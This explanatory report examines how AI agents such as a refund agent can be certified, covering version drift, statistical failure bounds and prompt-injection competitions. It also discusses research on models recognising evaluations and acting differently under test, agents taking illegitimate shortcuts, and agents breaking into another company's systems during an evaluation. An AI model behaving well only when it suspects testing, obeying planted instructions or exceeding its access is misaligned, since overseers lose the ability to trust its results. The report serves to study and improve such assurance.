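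In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. It may therefore be hard to say how much accuracy a system can lose before the loss "affects compliance".

The notes are also hard to classify. The recital describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. Notes that change the agent's decisions arguably fit this description, even though the model itself does not change.

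### The mistakes each rule risks

The main risk of the strict rule is that it will void good certificates. If that happens often enough, vendors will put off useful fixes, or buyers will stop caring whether a certificate is current.

The change-plan rule can let a bad change through if the plan is too broad. A plan that allows "improvements to the instructions" would allow the edit about photos. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define their initial assessment. A vendor will prefer a wide definition.

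A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn when patients get worse afterwards. The warning system sets its alarm thresholds from the risk estimates. The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it, as its plan allows, and the estimates improve for elderly patients. The warning system may then become less accurate, even though nobody changed it.

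The material-effect rule may miss changes that matter, because someone has to judge a change's effect before deciding whether to test for it. The vendor usually makes that judgment, and it saves money if it decides the effect is small.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the agent pays 3% of false claims when it gets its certificate, and each monthly update adds 0.3 percentage points. No update looks material beside the previous version, but after a year the rate is

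3% + 12 × 0.3% = 6.6%

which is more than twice the certified figure. The vendor should therefore compare each new version with the results in the certificate, not with last month's version.

A mix of the rules would probably suit the retailer best. New tools and wider permissions are rare and easy to detect, so they could void the certificate automatically. Model updates and memory growth are predictable enough to be covered by a change plan. For edits to the instructions, the certifier could require a short fixed test, run by someone other than the person who made the edit.

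### Weekly updates and a two-week recertification

If the vendor releases a new version every Monday and recertification takes two weeks, customers never use a certified version under the strict rule. Even if the assessor starts on version 1 the day it is released, version 2 replaces it a week before its certificate arrives. The same happens with every later version.

More generally, if updates come every *u* days and recertification takes *t* days, the version in use has a certificate for this share of the time:

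share = max(0, 1 − t/u)

| Time between updates | Recertification takes 14 days | Recertification takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 86% |
| 30 days | 53% | 97% |
| 91 days | 85% | 99% |

The vendor could instead hold each version back until it is certified. But an assessor who handles one version at a time can finish only 26 of the year's 52, so by the end of the year the other 26 are waiting and the newest certified version is about six months old. A second assessor would stop the queue from growing, but every update, including urgent security fixes, would still reach customers two weeks late.

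Two weeks is also optimistic for a full assessment, since a first AIUC-1 certificate takes at least four weeks. An agent updated weekly would go through about 13 versions between quarterly retests. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal only after changes that could affect the agent's level, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

The practical solution is to certify a procedure for updates. The certifier approves a set of automatic tests and a passing score once, the vendor runs the tests overnight before each release, and the certifier checks a sample of the results. This arrangement, called a change plan, relies less on the assessor's tests and more on the vendor to run the approved tests honestly.

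### Linking a certificate to the running software

All three rules require someone to notice that the agent has changed. A digital fingerprint, or hash, can help. It is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the number. If the certificate contains a fingerprint of the instructions, the retailer can see at once that they no longer match the certified version after the line about photos changes. A spelling correction would also change the fingerprint, so a person still has to decide whether the change matters.

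A signed manifest is a list of an agent's parts and permissions with a digital signature that reveals any tampering. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes manifests called behaviour certificates, which state which tools, files and other resources an agent may use. The software loads the certificate with the agent and enforces it while the agent runs. If the vendor connected the store-credit tool without updating the manifest, the agent couldn't use it.

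The developer can issue one of these certificates, or the organisation using the agent can sign its own after an inspection, so they are not necessarily independent. A manifest that identifies the model only by name would also still match after the AI company updates the model, because the name hasn't changed.

A manifest describes what should be running, while TRACE, an open standard that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, is meant to provide evidence of what did run. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), TRACE's "Trust Record" covers the model that ran, its environment, the class of data involved and the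 rules that were supposed to apply.

TRACE relies on hardware attestation, which in general works like this:

1. The agent's software starts in a protected part of a computer, where even the cloud company's administrators can't read its memory.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
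4. The retailer, called the relying party, acts on the verifier's answer.

TRACE links this evidence to the policies and the tools the agent used, in a record that others can check. If the certificate listed the same items, the retailer could compare the two automatically and would know within minutes that it was running an uncertified version.

Such records would help most with the silent model update, but only if the AI company's servers produce them too. The vendor rents the model, so a record from the vendor's computers can show that its software sent a request to the AI company, but not which version of the model processed it.

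A buyer should also find out which rules a record shows. Poireault describes it as linking the policies that were applied, whereas Decipher refers to the rules that were supposed to apply. If a check covers only the rules that were supposed to apply, an agent with its filters switched off might pass it.

OPAQUE argues that written policies can't prove which controls stayed in force. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument is sound, although OPAQUE sells the kind of technology that TRACE uses. Poireault reports that OPAQUE's chief executive goes further, claiming that wide use of TRACE would let people restrict agents' actions and prove afterwards what the agents did.

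For a refund, the record might prove that the certified agent used the certified tool to pay $150, but it can't show whether the parcel was broken. If the agent was too generous with refunds when the assessor tested it, the record will prove only that the same agent is still running.

### A dispute over which version the testers used

Testers and companies can also disagree about whether the tested version was ever the one people use. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the organisers of a January 2024 test describe how about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others asked five leading AI models questions that voters commonly ask. VOA reports that the testers judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 38% incomplete.

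The testers used developer interfaces, which connect other companies' software to a model. Meta, whose Llama 2 model was tested, criticised this method and contrasted it with using its public product, Meta AI. The organisers accept that the two kinds of interface don't always give the same answers, but point out that chatbots and other AI services are built on developer interfaces.

Meta has a point, because a chatbot includes more than its model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. A test of the model without this source could make the public product look worse than it is, and so might a test of ChatGPT from early October.

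The testers are also right that many people use these models through other companies' products, which may lack the official chatbot's safeguards. Asking the same questions through both interfaces would test whether the difference matters. If the error rates are close, the choice of interface explains little of the result, though the mistakes themselves could still differ.

The retailer could have the same argument with its vendor. Suppose an assessor tests the agent through a developer interface that bypasses the incoming filters, and the agent pays 8% of false claims. The vendor says the real figure is lower because the website's chat uses the filters. They can settle this by repeating the 400 false claims through the website's chat, with the same model and instructions. The certificate should then state which interface the assessor used, because a shop that connects its own app directly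 to the agent may also bypass the filters and pay 8% of false claims.

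## What passing the tests shows about failure rates

Suppose the retailer is running exactly the version that the assessor tested, and the agent passed every test. The certificate could still make three quite different claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed these tests | It paid no wrong refund in 5,000 trial conversations | The test records, with the agent's version and the way the assessor graded each result |
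| Its failure rate in stated conditions is below a bound | It pays a wrong refund in fewer than 0.06% of conversations with US customers about household goods | Independent tests that represent such conversations, and a calculation |
| It will never do a certain thing | It never refunds more than $200 on one order | A proof or code inspection that covers every possible request and every route to the payment system |

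A list of passed tests is easy to support but not very useful, because the retailer's customers won't have the same 5,000 conversations. No number of tests can show that the agent never fails, since the next conversation could be the first failure. The retailer mostly needs to know the failure rate.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

If the agent has the same probability *p* of paying a wrong refund in each conversation, and the results are independent, its chance of getting through *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 0.1%, the agent would pass 5,000 tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence against a rate that high. If *p* were 0.01%, it would pass them all about 61% of the time, so a clean record is only weak evidence against that rate.

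The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 5,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that has 100,000 conversations a month would issue 60 wrong refunds a month. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. A retailer could probably accept that many errors in refunds, but a clinic could not accept them in prescriptions.

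To support a limit of one in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 clean tests, and it could still pay ten wrong refunds a month. If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives a higher bound:

| Failures found | Bound from 5,000 tests | Tests needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 0.21% | 105,000 |
| 10 | 0.34% | 170,000 |

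The assessor has to fix the number of tests in advance. An assessor who plans 30,000 tests, finds one failure and then continues to 47,000 is more likely to certify a bad agent than one who stops as planned. Testing many versions also raises the chance that a bad agent passes. If a vendor runs 5,000 tests on each of 20 versions that all fail 0.06% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one version gets a clean record.

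The true failure rate can also be higher than the rate in a passing test. The change plan described earlier would let the vendor switch models if the agent paid no more than 12 of 400 unjustified claims. Twelve is 3% of the claims in the test, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 4.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, the plan would have to allow no more than six.

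The certificate should also say what the rate is a percentage of. If 2% of customers make false claims, 5,000 typical conversations contain about 100 false claims. If the agent refuses all of them, the test shows that it pays fewer than about 3% of false claims, which is about 0.06% of all conversations.

Establishing small differences between agents also takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studied agents choosing how to recover from a failed step. It estimates that when the options' success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, certifying the best one would take hundreds or thousands of runs per option. A vendor that runs 50 trials before and after an update can't reliably tell whether the agent got slightly worse.

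### When the tests resemble each other

Few testers write 5,000 conversations from scratch. They might write 500 templates, such as a complaint about a kettle that arrived cracked, and have a program produce ten variants of each with different names, products and wording. An agent that handles the cracked kettle correctly will probably handle a cracked teapot correctly too, so the 5,000 tests aren't independent.

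A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what they are worth. If each template has *m* variants and the correlation between their results is *ρ*,

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation is 0 if the variants' results are unrelated and 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. At 0.5, the 5,000 tests are worth

5,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 909

independent ones. The bound rises from 0.06% to about 0.33%, and the possible wrong refunds from 60 a month to 330.

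Adding variants of existing templates hardly raises the effective number of conversations. Ten more variants of each template would double the actual number but raise the effective number only from 909 to 952. Adding 500 new templates with one conversation each would raise the effective number to about 1,409, with a tenth as many extra conversations.

If every test passes, the assessor can't tell from the results how correlated the variants are, because they all agree whether or not they are related. The assessor could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the agent that failed some tests. If that isn't possible, the cautious choice is to count only the 500 templates, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

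Tests of an agent's security can be even more repetitive. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated tools for indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks already known to be weak spots. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other model in 11.

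The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. According to the researchers, this is because a tool tends to reuse a trick once it works, so thousands of attacks may be rewordings of a few. Both tools checked for variety, but only by measuring differences in wording. An assessor who reports "7,000 attacks tried" should therefore also report how many kinds of attack there were.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, and a second AI system that reviews its decisions misses 1% of false claims when tested alone. If the two errors are unrelated, only 0.01% of false claims get through. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that several layers of protection may fail at once if they use the same model. A false claim that convinces the agent may then also convince the reviewer, and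 the share that gets through could be close to 1%, so the assessor has to test the two together.

### The limits of testing

In 1993 two papers explained why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems, such as flight controls, that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

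Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The refund agent's target is much easier to test because it is only one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations, and testers can run thousands of conversations at once. If each conversation costs $0.20, an invented figure, the 30,000 clean tests cost $6,000. A target of one in a billion would need 3 billion tests and cost $600 million.

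Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a period without failures. For someone with no other information about the system, they derived

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where *t*₀ is the length of the failure-free period. There is an even chance that the system will run for the same period again without failing. Counting conversations instead of hours, 5,000 clean tests give an even chance of a wrong refund somewhere in the next 5,000 conversations. The chance of getting through a month of 100,000 without one is only 5,000/105,000, or about 5%.

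Someone with good reason to trust the agent beforehand can be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's track record adds less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all ten of the vendor's earlier agents met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance that it will miss its target. The formula assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones, which may be too optimistic.

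They also stressed that the tests must represent actual use. Passing a thousand tests with polite customers is poor evidence of how an agent will perform in the week after Christmas, when the shop is full of angry ones.

Faster computers have since made very long tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and the grading is right. For the retailer, grading may well be the weak point. If the grading program misses half of the wrong refunds, 5,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of 0.12%, not 0.06%. People can recheck a sample of the grades, which should include some conversations with known mistakes.

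Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and that it changes as technology does. They reject other writers' use of the 1993 paper as a source for a fixed numerical limit.

### Why attackers are different

The 0.06% bound applies to the average failure rate across customers like those in the tests. Suppose the agent has a weakness that only one strange sentence triggers, and ordinary customers write that sentence once in a million conversations. Testers who imitate ordinary customers will almost certainly miss it, and the bound will still be correct. But a fraudster who finds the sentence can use it every day and post it on a forum, and the failure rate in conversations that include it could be close to 100%.

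The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, contains both kinds of test. Reflection ran its Beam model as an agent and planted one fixed malicious message in the material the agent read. With a short defensive instruction switched on, the attack succeeded in 0.3% of 949 runs on one benchmark and in none of 560 on another. The report notes that observing no successes does not mean the failure rate is zero. If the runs are independent, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate against that attack for the 560 clean runs.

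The security company Gray Swan then tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario and learn which approaches worked. In the prompt-injection scenarios, individual attempts seldom succeeded, but the attacker could find a working attack in most scenarios by persisting. The setups differed, so the results don't measure the effect of persistence alone. They do show that a low success rate for one fixed message is weak evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker.

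Some simple arithmetic points the same way. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

and after 1,000 attempts it is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others. But a buyer who sees "0.5% attack success rate" on a certificate should ask how many attempts an attacker would get.

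### Public competitions to attack agents

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which members of the public win prizes for making agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large competition that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools in settings such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They tried to make the agents leak private information, take forbidden actions or break other rules. Automated judges assessed the results, and experts reviewed appeals.

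*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest successor with detailed published results. Contestants could only plant text in something the agent read, such as an email, web page or code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

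| | First competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The similar success rates are probably a coincidence, since the tasks, models and rules were different. In the 2025 competition, contestants got every model to commit every type of violation. The organisers then retried some of the best attacks on 19 models. One attempt per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

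In the successor competition, contestants defeated every model at least once, but the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the results, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help buyers choose a model.

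The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended. The rise would have slowed if contestants had been running out of weaknesses to find, so they would probably have found more in a longer competition.

These rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed against the retailer. The contestants could see the whole conversation before their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn, while a real attacker can continue the conversation. A few skilled contestants also produced a large share of the results.

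The models in both competitions are now old. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that clever attackers in the 2024 contests could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day, and that AI companies have made their models much more robust since then. Gray Swan held further rounds until August 2026, and in October it opened a competition with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The results of that competition don't seem to be public yet.

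A certificate could describe resistance to attack by the effort behind the tests. For example, it might state that three experienced testers who knew the full returns policy spent 120 hours trying to get an unjustified refund and succeeded twice. The retailer can compare that with the effort a fraudster might make to get $200. The statement also needs a date, because attackers keep finding new methods and adapting them to particular defences, as CAISI points out.

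### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Unlike tests, a proof can show that a hard limit holds for every request. An engineer who can read the refund tool's code can in principle prove this for the $200 limit, so the guarantee covers requests from attackers as well as ordinary customers.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the software itself. If the description omits the store-credit tool, the proof doesn't cover store credit. In 2011 they added that proof tools had improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

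Nobody can yet prove comparable statements about how a large language model will judge a customer's story. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write in *Controllable AI* that our ability to guarantee the behaviour of generative models remains limited. They argue that training alone can't certify behaviour that depends on context, because developers can't list every user, task and environment beforehand. They propose controllers that monitor the model as it runs and correct it. This is still mainly a research framework, with some working examples of the individual parts.

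Testers can give statistical guarantees for models of any size because they need only inputs and outputs. *Lumos* (2025) describes the standard procedure. The certifier defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it and counts the acceptable responses. The certifier then uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range for the true rate, the same method used for the bounds in the table of failures above. The result holds only for that distribution and that version of the system. If the certifier defines "customers with damaged goods" by a list of templates, the guarantee covers only conversations generated from those templates.

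Strict limits are hard to certify this way even for good systems. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used the method to decide when a model may answer alone and when it should pass a question to someone else. With an allowed error rate of 20%, only three combinations of model and question set could be certified. One of them got 8.1% of its test answers wrong. No combination passed when the allowed rate was 10%, partly because the samples were too small to prove a rate that low.

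Harmful tasks with several steps need a more complex calculation. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task that an agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones in order. An assessor starts the agent at each milestone several times, and it fails every time. The researchers ask how many attempts the agent could then make once deployed before the risk of it completing the whole task exceeds 1%.

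An agent's chance of completing a task with several milestones depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose there are four milestones, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt, and it can make 20 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, the chance that it completes the task is about one in 6 million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about one in 23,000.

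Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that ten failed tests at each of four milestones are enough to certify 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but only ten attempts if it erases none. Both figures are for a 1% risk at 97.5% confidence. The retailer could apply this result by having a refused claim also cancel the customer's identity check. A fraudster would then have to begin again, and the same tests would certify more attempts.

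The guarantee rests on the transport assumption, which the tests do not check. It requires that the chance of passing a milestone in use never exceed the chance in the tests, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. Suppose a hidden condition, present in 10% of cases, makes the agent succeed at every step, and the agent fails otherwise. Two milestones tested separately would each show a 10% success rate. If the steps were independent, the agent would pass both 1% of the time, but with the hidden condition it passes both 10% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also break the assumption by raising the chance of success on later attempts.

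An adversary can also wait for the assessor to finish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model decided when to interfere with a system under assessment. In one run, the assessor issued a certificate after the fifth trial, and 23 failures followed. The statistics were correct for the first five trials, but the adversary changed its behaviour once it inferred that certification was over. An agent that can detect when it is being tested could do the same without an outside adversary.

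## Whether an agent behaves in use as it does under test

A test result supports a claim about use only if the agent doesn't act differently because someone is testing it. The assessor assumes this when concluding from trial conversations that the retailer's agent will fail about as often with real customers. Running more trials doesn't make the assumption safer, because they only measure the agent's behaviour under test more precisely.

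A simple model shows what has to go wrong. Let *r* be the share of test conversations that the agent takes for tests, and *s* the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. It pays a share *a* of false claims when it takes the conversation for a test, and a share *b* when it doesn't. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (*r* − *s*) × (*b* − *a*)

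Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and pays 1% of false claims when it suspects a test and 6% otherwise. It then pays 2% of false claims in the tests and 5% in the shop. The two rates would be equal if the agent couldn't tell tests from real conversations (*r* = *s*), or if its decisions didn't depend on what it suspects (*a* = *b*). The rates don't depend on whether the agent mentions its suspicion.

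### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the emissions controls fully on during official emissions tests and turned them down on the road. In the US test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers.

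Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

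The same month, the agency told manufacturers that it might also test cars under other conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The European Union, which had been preparing a road test before the scandal, made one compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later tightened this to about 1.5 times. Since 2020, EU countries have also had to check cars already on the market.

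Regulators therefore kept the laboratory test and added measurements in real conditions. An assessor of AI agents can do much the same, but with two complications. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, so an inspector with the source code could have found it. Checking an agent's decisions in use is also harder than measuring nitrogen oxides on a road, because nobody can measure directly whether a customer's kettle arrived broken.

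### Whether models can tell

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and co-authors (2025) ran the first large experiment on whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

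Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that the ability grows steadily with size across 15 open models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

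These figures probably overstate what a model notices while it is working, since the researchers asked it directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real agent transcripts were mostly coding sessions, so the scores may not apply to refund claims.

### Whether models say so

Searching transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" can miss a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found that each one's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then collected 3,000 responses per model to questions from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. The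 internal signal also hardly predicted which responses would contain such a sign, with a correlation always below 0.19.

Some commercial models have said more openly that they suspect a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that it withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it voiced such suspicions so often.

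More recent models don't always voice them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a user becomes dependent on the model over many months. Nobody mentioned grading, and the model behaved well, but readouts of its internal activity described the conversation as a graded exercise. Its written reasoning raised the possibility of a role play only much later. More generally, written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could weaken further as models improve.

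### Whether models behave differently

For a certificate, the finding that matters is whether an agent behaves in use as it does under test, and the evidence on this is more mixed. The most direct comparison is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from researchers at OpenAI. It compares six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do.

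All six models did worse in the tests. This is the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern, so a certificate could understate how safe an agent is. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

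The retailer's agent could plausibly react similarly. If it takes a trial conversation for a test of politeness, it may approve a doubtful refund that it would normally refuse. It may refuse an honest customer's refund if it takes the same conversation for a test of fraud detection.

In a smaller experiment, one model behaved much better when told it was being tested, which is more worrying than the reverse. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice, who spent a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative.

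The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The extra line announced a test and said that it measured behaviour. This hints at the test's purpose, which is what mattered in the OpenAI experiment. The models were also different, and Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive than earlier models.

Researchers have also changed models' internal activity directly. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened internal signals linked to tests and fakery. Hua reports in a forum post that the model then said less often that it suspected a test. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, it also misbehaved more, and some altered versions behaved more like its predecessor. So part of its improvement over the older model may have depended on recognising tests, although weakening several signals at once could have had other effects.

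But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and co-authors, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and co-authors, who found that whether a model recognises a test and whether it acts on this vary independently.

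Anthropic now tries to count the cases where a model's recognition that it is being tested affects a decision. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the figures from Anthropic's latest system card. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from internal readouts that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. In the formula above, a buyer would learn that *a* and *b* probably differ but not which is larger.

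### Building more realistic tests

An assessor can build tests from records of real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, for example, uses recent conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do the same, because users' conversations are private. Unlike an independent researcher, the retailer holds its own customers' conversations and could let the assessor use them once it has removed names and addresses. The main work is that preparation and a privacy review.

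Old records also contain no examples of frauds that appear later, and the retailer may not know which past claims were false. The replies in them come from an earlier version of the agent and may look odd to a new model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, differences in which model had written the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how much those transcripts looked like tests to other models. Having a different model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect.

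The assessor can also measure how realistic a test looks. Li and colleagues do this by asking a model several yes-or-no questions about a transcript and taking the share of answers that point to a test. If four of five answers do, the score is 0.8. This method takes few resources, but the result depends on the questions. For one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4's answers almost never pointed to a test when it was asked about the motivation behind the request, but nearly always did when it was asked where the conversation came from. A low score might therefore mean only that the assessor asked the wrong questions.

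*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' suspicions depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was, so adding realistic detail may not be the best way to improve the score. In a trial of a refund agent, using claims that a real customer would have a reason to make may matter more than giving the trial customers proper addresses.

With little extra work, the assessor could also measure how much the agent's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. The assessor would run the same 400 false claims twice, once as normal and once with a line in the agent's instructions saying that this is a test of fraud detection. If the agent pays 12 claims the first time and two the second, its behaviour clearly depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Similar results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a suspicion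 that the agent forms on its own might affect it differently from being told.

### Testing the live service

Unannounced tests in the live shop are the closest equivalent to driving a car fitted with instruments on the road. With the retailer's consent, the assessor buys goods through ordinary accounts and makes false claims about some of them, without telling the vendor when. If the agent paid 8 of 400 false claims in the laboratory (2%) and pays 20 of 400 in the shop (5%), chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. If both tests used the same version of the agent, the certificate should give the higher figure.

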